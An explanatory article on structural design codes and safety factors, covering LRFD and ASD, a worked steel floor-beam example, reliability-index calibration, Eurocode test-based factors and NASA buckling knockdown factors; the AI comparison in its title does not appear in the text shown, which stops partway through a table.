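# Structural design codes and safety factors, and whether AI plans could be confined in the same way

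## What a structural code asks of a design

A structural design code is a set of rules for judging whether a proposed building or bridge is strong and stiff enough. The rules specify the loads a designer must assume, give formulas for the strength of beams, columns and joints, and set how far strength must exceed load. According to the Danish reliability engineer Palle Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, most structural design follows such a code, and in many countries the code has legal status.

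Codes matter so much in structural engineering because builders can seldom test the product. An aircraft maker can load a prototype wing until it breaks, but a bridge is usually too large for that, and only one will ever be built. Structural engineers therefore rely on calculation more than other engineers do, as Bruce Ellingwood explains in *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a short history published by the American standards institute NIST. They also learn less from finished buildings than one might expect. Thoft-Christensen points out that hardly anyone measures the stresses in them, and since most stay standing, their real reserve of strength remains unknown. The safety record is still good. He quotes figures showing that structural failures in the United Kingdom killed about 14 people a year in the early 1970s, roughly half of them during construction.

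### One floor beam

The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) writes the American code for steel buildings and publishes worked examples for students. One example, from AISC (2019), covers a steel floor beam 35 feet (10.7 metres) long that rests freely on a support at each end.

The designer starts with the loads, which are the forces on the structure from its own weight, from people and their belongings, and from wind, snow and earthquakes. This beam carries a dead load (the permanent weight of the floor) of 0.45 kip per foot and a live load (people and furniture) of 0.75 kip per foot. A kip is 1,000 pounds of force. Both figures are nominal values, fixed amounts that the code requires the designer to use, and the actual load on any given day isn't expected to match them exactly. The designer multiplies the dead load by 1.2 and the live load by 1.6, then adds the results to get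 1.74 kips per foot.

A load on a beam produces a bending moment, a turning effect measured as force times distance. For an even load *w* on a span *L*, the largest moment occurs at the middle and equals *wL*²/8. Here that is 1.74 × 35² / 8, or 266 kip-feet. The beam must be able to carry at least this moment.

The beam's resistance, or strength, is its capacity to carry this moment. The example uses a standard rolled section, the W18×50, an I-shape about 18 inches deep that weighs 50 pounds per foot. Its steel yields, or starts to stretch permanently, at a nominal stress of 50 kips per square inch. The shape's plastic section modulus, a tabulated property, is 101 cubic inches. Multiplying the two gives 5,050 kip-inches, or 421 kip-feet, the moment at which the whole depth of the section has yielded. The designer multiplies this nominal strength by 0.90 to get 379 kip-feet. Since this exceeds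 the required 266 kip-feet, the beam is strong enough, with 30 percent of its permitted strength unused.

A lighter beam might be strong enough, but a design must satisfy other conditions too. A limit state is a condition that a design must be shown not to reach. AISC's *Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* (2016) distinguishes strength limit states, at which a part has reached the most it can carry, from serviceability limit states, at which it no longer does its job properly. A floor can sag or bounce too much for normal use long before it is dangerous. In the example, the stiffness requirement determines the beam's size. The live load may bend the beam by no more than 1/360 of its span, or 1.17 inches, which requires a section with a moment of inertia (a measure of stiffness that depends on the shape) of 746 inches to the fourth power. The W18×50 has 800, about 7 percent more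 than it needs.

The strength formula is this short because the floor holds the beam's top edge against sideways movement along its whole length, and the plates that make up the I-shape are thick relative to their width. In this grade of steel, the specification allows the formula only if half the width of each flange, the horizontal plate at the top or bottom, is no more than about nine times its thickness. A beam with thinner flanges, or with long stretches free to move sideways, could buckle before it yielded, so the designer would have to use other formulas that give a lower strength.

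### One factor or several

A designer can check the same beam in an older way, with a single safety factor, which is the minimum ratio of a part's calculated strength to the calculated load on it. The designer adds the nominal loads without adjusting them, finds the moment they produce, and checks that it is no more than the nominal strength divided by 1.67.

| | Several factors (LRFD) | One factor (ASD) |
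|---|---|---|
| Load, kips per foot | 1.74 | 1.20 |
| Moment to carry, kip-feet | 266 | 184 |
| Nominal strength, kip-feet | 421 | 421 |
| Strength the designer may count on, kip-feet | 379 | 252 |
| Share of that strength in use | 70% | 73% |

The single-factor method comes from allowable stress design, the basis of structural codes until the 1960s. Engineers calculated stresses by assuming the structure would always spring back to its original shape, and kept them below some fraction of the stress at which the material yields, breaks or buckles. A limit of 60 percent of the yield stress implies a factor of 5/3, which is the 1.67 above. According to NIST, that number was a value judgment the standard's writers made from past experience, and no one knew what risk of failure it implied. The modern version compares strengths instead of stresses but keeps the initials ASD, which now stand for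 allowable strength design.

Load and resistance factor design, or LRFD, replaces the one number with several. In *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (1980), the study behind the load factors in American building codes, the National Bureau of Standards gives the general form of the check:

φR ≥ Σ γQ

R is the nominal resistance for the limit state, such as the 421 kip-feet above. The resistance factor φ (phi) is less than one and lowers R to allow for actual strength that falls short of the calculated figure. Q is the effect of one kind of load on the part, such as the moment caused by the live load alone. Each Q has its own load factor γ (gamma), generally above one, which raises it to allow for loads heavier than the nominal ones and for errors in calculating their effect. Σ (sigma) means adding up the factored effects of all the loads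 that act together. In the Eurocodes, the European family of codes, such factors are called partial factors. Committees now choose the factors by calibration, adjusting them until designs made by the code reach a target level of reliability.

For an ordinary floor, the two methods hardly differ. With the loads in the example, LRFD requires a nominal strength 1.61 times the nominal load effect, against 1.67 under the single factor. The LRFD ratio depends on the mix of loads. It falls to 1.56 for a beam that carries only dead load, for which the 1980 study sets a load factor of 1.4, and approaches 1.78 when nearly all the load is live. The methods agree when the live load is three times the dead load. LRFD uses several factors to produce this variation, because an engineer can estimate the weight of a concrete slab far more accurately than the weight of whatever tenants will put on it over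 fifty years.

The difference becomes serious when loads oppose each other. Suppose the weight of a tall building presses down on a windward column with 100 units of force, while the design wind lifts it with 90. The nominal loads leave 10 units of compression, and a designer who applied a single safety factor to the column's strength would see no sign of trouble. But a wind 12 percent above its nominal value would put the column into tension and pull at its foundation. For this case, the 1980 study combines 0.9 times the dead load with 1.3 times the wind. That gives 90 minus 117, an uplift of 27 units, so the designer has to anchor the column. Thoft-Christensen calls separate factors essential in this situation.

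Other combinations cover loads that are unlikely to peak together. Designers count only half the nominal live load when they apply the full wind load, because a floor is seldom at its fullest during the worst storm in decades. Allowable stress design handled this more crudely, by cutting the safety factor by a quarter whenever the loads included wind.

Both methods remain in use. AISC has since replaced the 2016 specification with a 2022 edition (AISC, 2023). The public draft of that edition, *Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* (AISC, 2020), kept ASD and left the LRFD inequality unchanged.

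### From proof loads to written codes

Before the mid-nineteenth century, few builders could calculate the strength of a beam. They trusted a girder because one like it had stood, or they applied a proof load by laying the girder across two supports and piling weight on it. Proof loading continued after it was no longer needed. In 1851 Joseph Paxton reportedly had men march over the beams of the Crystal Palace and cannonballs rolled across them to reassure the public.

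Railway engineers could rely less on precedent, since trains were heavier and faster than anything earlier bridges had carried. On 24 May 1847 a bridge with cast-iron girders collapsed under a passenger train at Chester, dropping it into the River Dee and killing five people. Railway engineers propped up similar bridges, including one at York, and the government appointed a commission on the use of iron in railway structures. The National Railway Museum notes that the commission's 1849 report contained much technical analysis of different grades of iron. The commission also asked leading engineers how large a safety factor should be. According to *1849-1850 Royal Commission bridge safety factor study*, a set of extracts from university lectures in which the lecturer tells the story from memory, one engineer proposed three, another seven, and the commission settled on six.

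Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the best-known engineer of the day, thought the inquiry was a mistake. He wrote to the commission that official rules would "embarrass and shackle the progress of improvement tomorrow" and would protect incompetent men, who could make the worst blunders as long as they followed the rules.

Safety factors spread anyway, at first as advice. An old building manual, reproduced in Chest of Books' *Safe Or Working Stresses For Cast Iron Wrought Iron And Steel*, lists the values that eminent engineers recommended. For cast iron, one authority gave 4 for a water tank, 6 for a girder under a steady load and 10 for a pillar exposed to sideways blows. The manual offers little theory for these figures, but they are higher where the load is less certain. The greatest load on a water tank is nearly certain because the tank cannot be more than full, whereas nobody can predict how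 hard a cart will hit a pillar. *Factors of safety* (2025) also uses a tank to explain the principle. If the possible loads and the possible strengths are drawn as two humps on one axis, failure is possible where the humps overlap. Wide humps must be further apart than narrow ones to keep the overlap small, and the safety factor is the distance between them.

A safety factor could readily be converted into a permitted stress, which was easier to use. Chest of Books' *Working Stresses* divides the strength of good bar iron, nearly 28 tons per square inch, by 4 to get a limit of almost 7 tons. It lowers that limit to 6 tons to allow for the shocks of wind, and to 5 where the quality of the iron is unknown. AISC's first specification, issued in 1923, allowed 18 kips per square inch in bending for a steel that yielded at 33, a factor of about 1.8.

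NIST confirms that safety factors generally fell, but part of the drop from six to 1.67 over a century and a half comes from a change in how engineers calculate them. Victorian engineers used the load that broke the iron, whereas modern engineers use the stress at which steel yields, and steel can carry a good deal more after it yields. The steel in the floor beam yields at 50 kips per square inch and has a nominal breaking strength of 65. Limiting its stress to 50/1.67, or 30, gives a factor of about 2.2 by the Victorian method.

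Judgment of this kind worked as long as building methods changed slowly and engineers had time to learn from failures. Destructive storms and earthquakes in the late 1960s and 1970s exposed gaps in the codes, and by then researchers could use probability to describe loads and strengths. Separate committees also wrote the codes for steel, concrete and timber. If each had devised its own load factors, a designer who put a concrete slab on a steel frame would have had to work with two sets of loads. Ellingwood and three colleagues therefore produced one set of load factors for all materials. It entered the American load standard in 1982, and AISC published a matching specification in 1986.

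### What can make the calculation wrong

*A history of the safety factors* (2011) opens with the oddity that designers use computers to calculate loads and stresses to a hundredth of a percent, then add a margin of 50 to 100 percent. Accurate arithmetic does not help much when the numbers and formulas that go into it may be wrong, which can happen in three ways.

Natural scatter is the ordinary variation in loads, materials and dimensions. Two beams from the same mill differ slightly in strength, and two offices of the same size hold different amounts of paper. Engineers can measure scatter by sampling. Samples are always limited, so the statistics are uncertain too, and Thoft-Christensen counts this as a separate uncertainty.

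Model error is the difference between what a calculation predicts and what the real structure does. It remains even when every input is correct, because the formula leaves things out. For example, an engineer may treat a support as a free hinge when bolts and rust have made it stiff.

A gross error is a human mistake in design, construction or use. Thoft-Christensen's examples include an engineer who reads kilograms as newtons, a builder who puts in 20-millimetre reinforcing bars where the drawing shows 40, and an owner who turns a house into a public library. He attributes the vast majority of structural failures to such mistakes. In his simplified calculation, a part made with the correct grade of steel has about a 1 in 770 chance of failing. With the next grade down, which looks the same on site, the chance is about 1 in 6. He says the numbers are arbitrary, but a safety margin sized for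 random variation gives little protection against a mistake that large.

Codes guard against these dangers in two ways, both used for the floor beam. First, they limit the form of the design. The short strength formula applies only to stocky sections with sideways support, made from approved steels, because engineers have studied how beams behave under those conditions. Second, they add margin, here through the factors 1.2, 1.6 and 0.90. Gross errors require a separate safeguard, which is to have another person check the work.

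### Who checks, and with what authority

The designer checks the design first. In American practice a licensed engineer, the engineer of record, seals the drawings and takes responsibility for them. For large or unusual structures, the owner or the authorities may also bring in an independent engineer to check the design. The checker does not need to know how the designer chose a W18×50 beam. Both engineers put the span, loads and section into published formulas, and both should find a bending moment of 266 kip-feet against a capacity of 379. If their results differ, one of them has made a mistake, and they can find it by comparing their calculations line by line.

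The drawings then go to a public official, in most places someone at the city or county building department, whom the specification calls the authority having jurisdiction. The official enforces the code and can refuse a permit. During construction, inspectors compare the steel and welds with the approved drawings, because the fabricator may ship the wrong beam even when the calculations are correct.

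The official's power comes from legislation, but the technical rules usually begin as a private document. The committee for the American load standard included researchers, manufacturers, building officials and professional bodies. According to the National Bureau of Standards, the standard's approval meant that affected parties had had a chance to comment and that the committee had treated opposing views fairly. Such a standard gains legal force when a state or city adopts a building code that refers to it. The International Building Code, a model code that American states and cities can adopt, has referred to these load factors since its 2000 edition.

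A building can be approved without relying on the formulas, even though they have legal force. Where the steel specification does not cover a case, AISC permits the designer to use tests or special analysis if the authority having jurisdiction approves. The official must then judge evidence specific to that design, which is slower and harder than comparing two numbers such as 266 and 379.

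## How load and resistance factors are set

The factors 1.2, 1.6 and 0.90 in the floor beam calculation come from a research programme that began at Washington University in St. Louis in 1969. Its first results covered only steel. In *Load and Resistance Factor Design for Steel*, Ravindra and Galambos (1978) derived factors for steel buildings from the averages and scatter of loads and strengths. Galambos explains in *Load and Resistance Factor Design* that the loads were the hardest part because the load factors also had to suit other materials. The work therefore moved in 1979 to the National Bureau of Standards, where Theodore Galambos joined Bruce Ellingwood, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell. The four estimated how reliable members were under the existing codes, used the results to choose reliability targets, and solved for factors that would meet them.

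### The reliability index

Let R now stand for a beam's actual strength, and Q for the largest load effect it meets in 50 years. Both vary around their means, Rm and Qm. The coefficient of variation, V, is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a V of 0.13 for strength means that the standard deviation is 13 percent of the mean strength.

The beam reaches its limit state when Q exceeds R, which is the same as saying that the logarithm of R/Q drops below zero. The reliability index β (beta) is the number of standard deviations between the average value of that logarithm and zero:

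β = ln(Rm/Qm) / √(VR² + VQ²)

The numerator of β measures how far the average strength exceeds the average load, and the denominator measures the combined uncertainty in the two. A designer can raise β by adding steel. Better data can also raise it, without any change to the beam, if they show less scatter than engineers had assumed.

If the logarithm of R/Q follows the normal, bell-shaped distribution, each value of β corresponds to one probability of failure.

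| β | Probability of failure | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 4.0% | 1 in 25 |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 1 in 160 |
| 3.0 | 0.13% | 1 in 740 |
| 3.5 | 0.023% | 1 in 4,300 |
| 3.8 | 0.007% | 1 in 14,000 |

"Failure" here means reaching the limit state, so a steel beam that has failed by yielding may still be standing. The National Bureau of Standards calls these probabilities "notional", meaning that they are suitable for comparing designs but do not predict how many beams will fail. Galambos points out that the formula also leaves out gross errors.

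### A steel beam worked through

Consider a steel beam with a bending moment of 1 unit from its nominal dead load and 2 units from its nominal live load. The code requires 0.9R, where R is the nominal strength, to be at least 1.2 × 1 + 1.6 × 2, or 4.4, so R must be at least 4.89. In this example, the designer provides exactly that strength, and the statistics come from the 1980 study's appendices.

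| | Nominal | Mean ÷ nominal | Mean | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 4.89 | 1.07 | 5.23 | 0.13 |
| Dead load | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Live load | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 |

The mean total load is 3.05. Its standard deviation combines 0.105 from the dead load and 0.50 from the live load. Squaring the two, adding them and taking the root gives 0.511, and dividing by 3.05 gives a VQ of 0.168. Then

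β = ln(5.23/3.05) / √(0.13² + 0.168²) = 0.539 / 0.212 = 2.54

That corresponds to a notional failure probability of about 0.55 percent over 50 years, or 1 in 180. Nearly all the scatter in the load comes from the people and furniture.

The strength figures combine three comparisons. In tests, beams of this kind carried on average 1.02 times what the formula predicted, with a V of 0.06. The steel yielded at 1.05 times its specified stress, with a V of 0.10, and the rolled shapes matched their handbook dimensions on average, with a V of 0.05. Multiplying the three means gives 1.07, and combining the three V values gives 0.13.

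The load figures depend more on opinion. Most published studies put the average dead load at its nominal value, but the group used 1.05 times that value because many practising engineers felt that designers tend to underestimate the weight of a building. For the live load, surveys and models of office floors gave a V of very roughly 0.14. The group also allowed 0.20 for error in the load model and 0.05 for error in the structural analysis. Combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, the three figures give 0.25. The 0.20 is a professional estimate, and it contributes more to the total than the survey data do. If the group had chosen 0.10 instead, the same beam would have a β of 3.0 and a failure probability of about 1 in 800. Changing this one estimate can therefore change the calculated failure probability by a factor of four, which is a good reason to treat that probability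 as notional.

The National Bureau of Standards used a more elaborate method than this formula and got almost the same result. For a steel beam with φ at 0.90, its method gives a β of 2.5, whether the basic live load is equal to the dead load or twice as large. The basic live load is the load before the reduction that codes allow for large floors, which are seldom full everywhere at once. For the floor area in that calculation, the reduction leaves 72 percent of the basic live load, so a basic live-to-dead load ratio of 2 becomes an actual ratio of about 1.45. The simple formula gives a β of 2.6 at that ratio.

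The small remaining difference comes from the shape of the distributions. The simple formula uses only means and scatters. The bureau's computer program also accounted for the lopsided distribution of the largest live load in 50 years, which makes very high values more likely than the simple formula implies.

The elaborate method was also used because some simple versions of the index give different answers for the same beam, depending on how the engineer writes the problem down. In the 1980 study's example of a beam under a fixed load, an index based on the plain difference between strength and load is 3.97 if the engineer compares bending moments and 4.28 if the engineer compares stresses. The logarithmic version varies less, at 5.25 and 5.26. The program searches for the combination of values at which failure is most likely and measures the distance to that point, which gives 5.14 however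 the engineer states the problem.

### From existing codes to a target

The group began calibration by running the program on steel, concrete, aluminium, timber and masonry members that just satisfied the codes of the 1970s, and found that their reliability varied widely.

| Member and loading under the codes of the 1970s | Typical β |
|---|---|
| Steel beam, dead and live load | 2.5 |
| Concrete beam, dead and live load | 2.8 |
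| Steel beam, dead load and snow | 2.9 |
| Glued-laminated timber beam, dead and live load | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Concrete beam in shear, minimum reinforcement | 2.0 |
| Welds and bolts in steel | about 4 |
| Brick wall, inspected work | 7.4 |
| The same wall, uninspected work | 4.7 |
| Steel beam, mainly wind | about 2 |
| Steel beam, earthquake, Boston | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, earthquake, Los Angeles | 1.5 |
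| Steel beam, wind acting against dead load | 1.1 to 1.5 |

From this survey, the group chose three target reliability indices: 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind is included, and 1.75 for earthquakes. It described them as representative averages for commonly used members. They are not arithmetic means of the whole survey, because masonry walls with indices above 7 would have made those means much higher.

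The next step is to calculate the factors from a target β. For the steel beam above, a β of 3.0 requires ln(Rm/Qm) to be 3 × 0.212, or 0.636. The mean strength must then be 1.89 times the mean load, or 5.76, which corresponds to a nominal strength of 5.39. If the load factors stay at 1.2 and 1.6, φ has to be 4.4/5.39, or about 0.82.

That calculation takes the load factors as given. To find them as well, engineers use the design point, which is the most likely combination of load and strength at failure. *Structural Safety Criteria* (Köhler, 2025), a set of lectures at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives a simple example. A bar has a strength that averages 1 kilonewton per square millimetre, with a standard deviation of 0.10. It carries a load that averages 1 kilonewton, with a standard deviation of 0.34. To reach a β of 3.8, calculated from the simple difference between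 strength and load, the bar needs an area of about 2.6 square millimetres.

If this bar does fail, the load will most likely be about twice its average and the material about 23 percent weaker than average. The factors are therefore 2.0 on the average load and 0.77 on the average strength, which make the factored load exactly equal to the factored strength. The load gets the larger adjustment because it is more uncertain. Codes apply their factors to nominal values, so the factors above must be converted. A nominal load well above the average needs a smaller factor.

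Factors found in this way suit only one mix of loads. The ideal live load factor rises with the share of live load, so a code that was exact everywhere would need a different set of factors for every beam. The group wanted a single set. For each combination of loads, it squared the difference between the nominal strength that would hit the target exactly and the strength that a fixed set of factors would require, then weighted the result by how often designers encounter that combination. It then looked for the factors that minimized the total. For steel beams under dead and live load, it gave the most weight, 35 percent, to a ratio of 2. The weights were the group's best estimates, based on little data.

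The group adjusted the computer's answers before they went into the code. The best dead load factor was about 1.10, but the group doubted that the profession would accept a figure so low and fixed it at 1.2. With a dead load factor of 1.2, the best live load factor was 2.10 for steel beams, 1.83 for a common type of concrete beam and 4.10 for one kind of brick wall, so a common factor had to be a compromise. Both 1.6 and 1.7 worked, and the group chose 1.6 because it left the materials committees more room to choose φ. For steel beams in earthquakes, the best fit paired a load factor of 2.31 with a φ of 1.25, which would have raised the beam's calculated strength instead of lowering it. The group set the earthquake factor at 1.5 to bring φ back into its usual range.

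The result was this list, where S stands for snow, W for wind and E for earthquake.

| Combination | Main purpose | Target β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4D | Dead load almost alone | none |
| 1.2D + 1.6L | Floors | 3.0 |
| 1.2D + 1.6S + (0.5L or 0.8W) | Roofs | 3.0 |
| 1.2D + 1.3W + 0.5L | Wind | 2.5 |
| 1.2D + 1.5E + (0.5L or 0.2S) | Earthquake | 1.75 |
| 0.9D − (1.3W or 1.5E) | Uplift and overturning | 2.0 |

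The smaller terms follow from Turkstra's rule, which assumes that the worst total load occurs when one load is at its lifetime peak and the others are at everyday values. For example, an office floor designed for a basic live load of 50 pounds per square foot carries only about 12 on an average day.

Once the load factors were fixed, each materials committee could choose its own φ. For beams, the steel committee had figures from the 1980 study: when the basic live load equals the dead load, a φ of 0.80 gives a β of 3.1, 0.85 gives 2.8, and 0.90 gives 2.5. The draft that Galambos described in 1981 had a φ of 0.85 for beams, though he warned that the number might change. AISC's specification now uses 0.90. An ordinary steel floor beam therefore has a β below the 3.0 that the group used to derive the load factors, and close to its value under the old code. The draft's target β for connections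 was higher, about 4.0, in keeping with the traditional practice of making joints stronger than the members they join.

Few beams changed much in size. The National Bureau of Standards calculated that, with φ at 0.85, a typical steel roof beam would need 4 percent more strength than under the old code and a typical floor beam 4 percent less. The new factors made reliability more consistent. In representative cases, β ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 under the old steel code, depending on the loads, and from 2.5 to 3.0 under the new factors.

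### Why past practice sets the target

The targets came from the buildings that engineers were already designing, not from a judgment about how much risk the public ought to accept. The group said that the new rules "should lead to designs which are essentially the same, in an overall sense". It could have weighed the cost of extra strength against the losses it would prevent, and it mentioned including whole-life cost in the fitting, but it judged a simpler measure more suitable for a first attempt.

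Such a procedure can carry old mistakes into a new code. If engineers had been underestimating the wind for fifty years, calibration would give a low β for wind, which would then become the target. The notional probability of failure at the wind target is nearly five times that at the gravity target, and at the earthquake target it is about thirty times. The group told the profession that it would have to show that the usual wind and earthquake calculations were cautious, show that floors were safer than they needed to be, explain why lower safety was acceptable for wind and earthquakes, or raise those loads. It saw arguments for and against all four options and left the choice to a wider debate. For wind that works against the dead load, the group calculated that a target of 2.5 would require a wind factor of 1.5, but it kept 1.3, which matched existing practice.

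The case for calibration is that the old designs survived in use, which is better evidence than the calculated probabilities. If the figure of 1 in 180 were true, one in every 180 beams built to the bare minimum would reach its limit within 50 years. Records of building failures show no sign of a rate that high. One reason the calculated rate is too high is hidden safety, the extra strength that cautious simple models leave out. A committee that set its target from a theory of acceptable risk and compared it with these inflated probabilities would add steel to guard against failures that do not occur.

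Calibration avoids this because many errors in the statistics cancel. The steel beam calculation used a judged figure of 0.20 for error in the live load model. Under the old single factor of 1.70, the beam needed a nominal strength of 5.1 and had a β of 2.7. If the judged figure should have been 0.10, the old beam's β was really 3.3. A committee that wanted to match the old beam would then raise its target from 2.7 to 3.3, but φ would be 0.86 either way. The statistics affect the outcome only when the committee compares different members, such as a concrete roof and a light steel one. Köhler makes a related point about European practice, arguing that a required reliability is relative to the simplified model engineers use to calculate it, not an absolute standard.

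Survival is stronger evidence for some loads than for others. Millions of floors have carried crowds and filing cabinets for decades, so their record is good evidence about the live load factor. Far fewer buildings have been through the earthquake they were designed for, and a tower that has stood in Los Angeles for forty years without a strong earthquake has not yet been tested by one. Past practice therefore supports the earthquake target of 1.75 less than it supports the other targets. The group admitted that its treatment of earthquakes was provisional, partly because the code's earthquake forces bore little relation to how a building behaves when the ground shakes hard. Survival also cannot show that a design is stronger than it needs to be, because overbuilt structures survive too.

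Committees can correct weaknesses that calibration exposes. Concrete beams in shear had some of the lowest reliability indices in the survey, between 1.9 and 2.4, although shear failure is brittle and gives little warning. For such failures the 1980 study tried a target of 3.5, against 3.0 for failures that develop slowly. For beams with minimum reinforcement, the higher target required a φ of 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.85 in the concrete code of the time, which used slightly different load factors. The study also suggested that masonry committees could relax their rules for walls loaded near the centre and perhaps tighten them for walls loaded near the edge. In these cases, past practice set the general level of safety, and the calculation identified the members that departed from it.

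### Recalibration since 1980

American bridges have a separate code, published by AASHTO, the association of state highway departments. Its live load is traffic, and the factors in its 2014 edition were still based on statistics from the 1970s and early 1980s. The truck data came from a 1975 Canadian survey of fewer than 10,000 vehicles. Nowak and Iatsko (2017), in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, repeated the calibration with records of 34 million vehicles weighed by sensors in the road at 37 sites in 18 states. They simulated these vehicles crossing spans of 30 to 200 feet and projected the largest load effect in 75 years.

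The existing code did well. It gave steel, reinforced concrete and prestressed concrete girders a β of about 3.5 with little variation, although its designers had set the original factors using a tiny fraction of the data. The main exception was short spans, for which the code's standard truck load was too light.

Nowak and Iatsko objected to the way the code divided its margin. The original calibration had set the load factors first, two standard deviations above the average load, and then adjusted φ until β was close to its target. For steel girders this left φ at 1.0, with the whole explicit margin on the load side. They calculated both sides from the design point instead, which gave dead load factors of 1.03 to 1.17, live load factors mostly between 1.4 and 1.55, and a φ for steel of 0.85. After rounding up the load factors and raising φ to compensate, they proposed the following change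 for steel girders, where L includes the bounce of moving trucks:

- 2014 code: 1.25D + 1.75L ≤ 1.0R, with a factor of 1.50 on the weight of the road surface
- Proposal: 1.20D + 1.60L ≤ 0.90R, with 1.20 on the road surface as well

Dividing by φ gives a required strength of 1.33D + 1.78L, slightly more than before, although the proposed load factors alone look less demanding. Across all the bridges studied, the new formula would require 3 to 5 percent more bending strength. The researchers too judged success by closeness to the existing safety target, so they used the new traffic data to test the factors without reconsidering how safe a bridge should be. They did not account for newer material tests, which suggest that girders are on average 5 to 10 percent stronger than the original calibration assumed, because the statistics for complete girders were not ready.

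Their numbers for steel are the same as those in the building codes. The American Society of Civil Engineers now publishes the load standard, and its current edition, ASCE 7-22, keeps the 1980 factors for floors, 1.2D + 1.6L. The factors for wind, snow and earthquake have dropped to 1.0 because the standard now specifies rarer and more severe events, so the nominal load already includes most of the margin that the factor used to add.

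European codes state a higher target. The first-generation Eurocode for the basis of design, EN 1990:2002, gives a β of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, while the American target for floors is 3.0. The two indices are not directly comparable because they were calculated with different statistics for loads and strengths, so the roughly twenty-fold difference in the table of probabilities does not show that European buildings are that much safer. The European standards body CEN published a second-generation EN 1990 in 2023, which keeps the method of partial factors. The rest of the new suite is due by 2027, and countries are to withdraw the first generation by March 2028.

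## What the margin covers and what it does not

The strength formula for the steel beam was nearly right. Test beams carried on average 1.02 times the moment it predicted, with a coefficient of variation of 0.06. Engineers cannot assume that every formula is this accurate, and a margin can allow for model error only if somebody has measured it. European engineers measure it using the procedure in Annex D of *EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005), the first-generation Eurocode on the basis of design.

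### From test results to a factor

The engineer begins with a formula that predicts strength from properties such as yield stress and depth, and a laboratory loads a set of specimens until they fail. The engineer puts each specimen's measured dimensions and material strength into the formula, because using nominal values would mix the ordinary scatter of the steel with the error of the formula. If the formula were perfect, every point on a plot of measured against predicted strength would fall on a 45-degree line.

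Real points scatter, and two statistics describe how. The first is the slope *b* of the best-fitting line through the origin. With *rt* for a predicted strength and *re* for a measured one,

b = Σ(re × rt) / Σ(rt²)

The second is the spread around that line. Each specimen has an error term δ = re/(b × rt), and if *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithms of these terms, their coefficient of variation is

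Vδ = √(exp(s²) − 1)

Here is an invented set of five beams, with strengths in kilonewton-metres.

| Predicted | Measured | Measured ÷ predicted | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 108 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 150 | 147 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 214 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| 250 | 245 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 321 | 1.07 | 1.03 |

The slope is 1.04, so the formula is slightly cautious on average, and Vδ is 0.05. The engineer combines this with the scatter of the yield stress and the dimensions, using the steel beam's figures of 0.10 and 0.05. The engineer then sets the design strength 3.04 standard deviations below the average, so that about one member in a thousand would be weaker. The 3.04 is the European target β of 3.8 multiplied by 0.8, the share of the target assigned to strength. For these beams, the design strength is 71 percent of what the formula predicts for average material. Dividing the nominal strength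 by the design strength gives the partial factor.

That 71 percent assumes unlimited tests. The next five beams might scatter more than the first five, so the Eurocode replaces 3.04 with 7.85 for the part of the uncertainty that comes from the formula. The design strength drops to 64 percent. With four tests the multiplier is 11.40 and the design strength is 60 percent, while with thirty tests it is 70 percent. An engineer who knows less about a formula therefore has to use more material, and can save some of it by running more tests.

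If the scatter is too large to give an economical design, the engineer can add a neglected property to the formula or sort the specimens into groups and fit each one separately. Sorting can leave very few tests in each group, but under the Eurocode the engineer may choose the multiplier by the total number of tests in the original series. When earlier tests have already established the formula and its scatter, very few new ones are enough. With a coefficient of variation of 0.11, an engineer may take 70 percent of a single test result as the characteristic strength, the value that only 5 percent of members should fall below. After two or three consistent tests, the figure is 80 percent. All these results hold only for the kinds of specimen and loading tested.

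Few of the Eurocodes' factors actually began this way. According to *EN 1990:2002+A1:2005*, most of them come mainly from calibration to long building experience.

### Thin cylinders

Rocket tanks and booster casings are thin-walled cylinders, and under compression along their length they can buckle suddenly and collapse. For a cylinder of moderate length in an ordinary metal, theory puts the buckling stress at

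σ = 0.605 × E × t/r

where E is the stiffness of the material, t the wall thickness and r the radius. When aircraft designers began to use such shells in the late 1920s, laboratories found that some buckled at as little as 10 percent of the theoretical load. NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020) adds that nominally identical cylinders, tested by the same researcher, gave widely different results.

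An average ratio is little use to a designer when the results scatter that much. NASA's rule instead multiplies the theoretical stress by a "knockdown factor" γ, a curve drawn along the lower edge of the data:

γ = 1 − 0.901 × (1 − e^(−φ)), with φ = √(r/t) / 16

| Radius ÷ wall thickness | γ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 |
| 1,500 | 0.18 |

In theory, an aluminium cylinder with a radius of 2 metres and a 4-millimetre wall should buckle at about 85 newtons per square millimetre, but the designer may count on only 27. Most of the evidence for such reductions, known as knockdown factors, comes from about 200 compression tests and 145 bending tests made between 1928 and 1960.

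Engineers used such factors for years before anyone could explain them. In 1950 Donnell and Wan showed that slight unevenness left in the wall by manufacturing can account for the low results. A compressed cylinder can also rest in buckled shapes at far lower loads, and a small dent lets it jump to one of them early. Designers did not need to know this, because the test cylinders had dents too. A factor taken from tests can cover an error that nobody understands, as long as the specimens contain whatever causes it.

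The same dependence on the specimens limits the rule. Cylinders made with modern precision often carry 70 to 90 percent of the theoretical load, so the old curve makes them heavier than they need to be. For layered walls, NASA recommends a slightly modified version of the curve based on only twelve cylinders. For cylinders longer than five times their radius, it advises caution because no test has confirmed the curve at those lengths. A designer may replace the knockdown factor with a detailed computer simulation, but the model has to include measured or worst-case dents, and NASA asks that its results agree with tests to within about 10 percent.

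### A formula that is 20 percent too optimistic

The cylinder tests revealed the error. Suppose instead that the steel beam formula is wrong and nobody has noticed, so that real beams have only 80 percent of the strength that the committee believed. The average strength in the earlier example falls from 5.23 to 4.18, while the average load stays at 3.05. Then

β = ln(4.18/3.05) / 0.212 = 1.49

The probability of failure over 50 years rises from 0.55 percent to nearly 7 percent.

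| Real strength below the assumed strength by | β | Probability of failure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.54 | 0.6% | |
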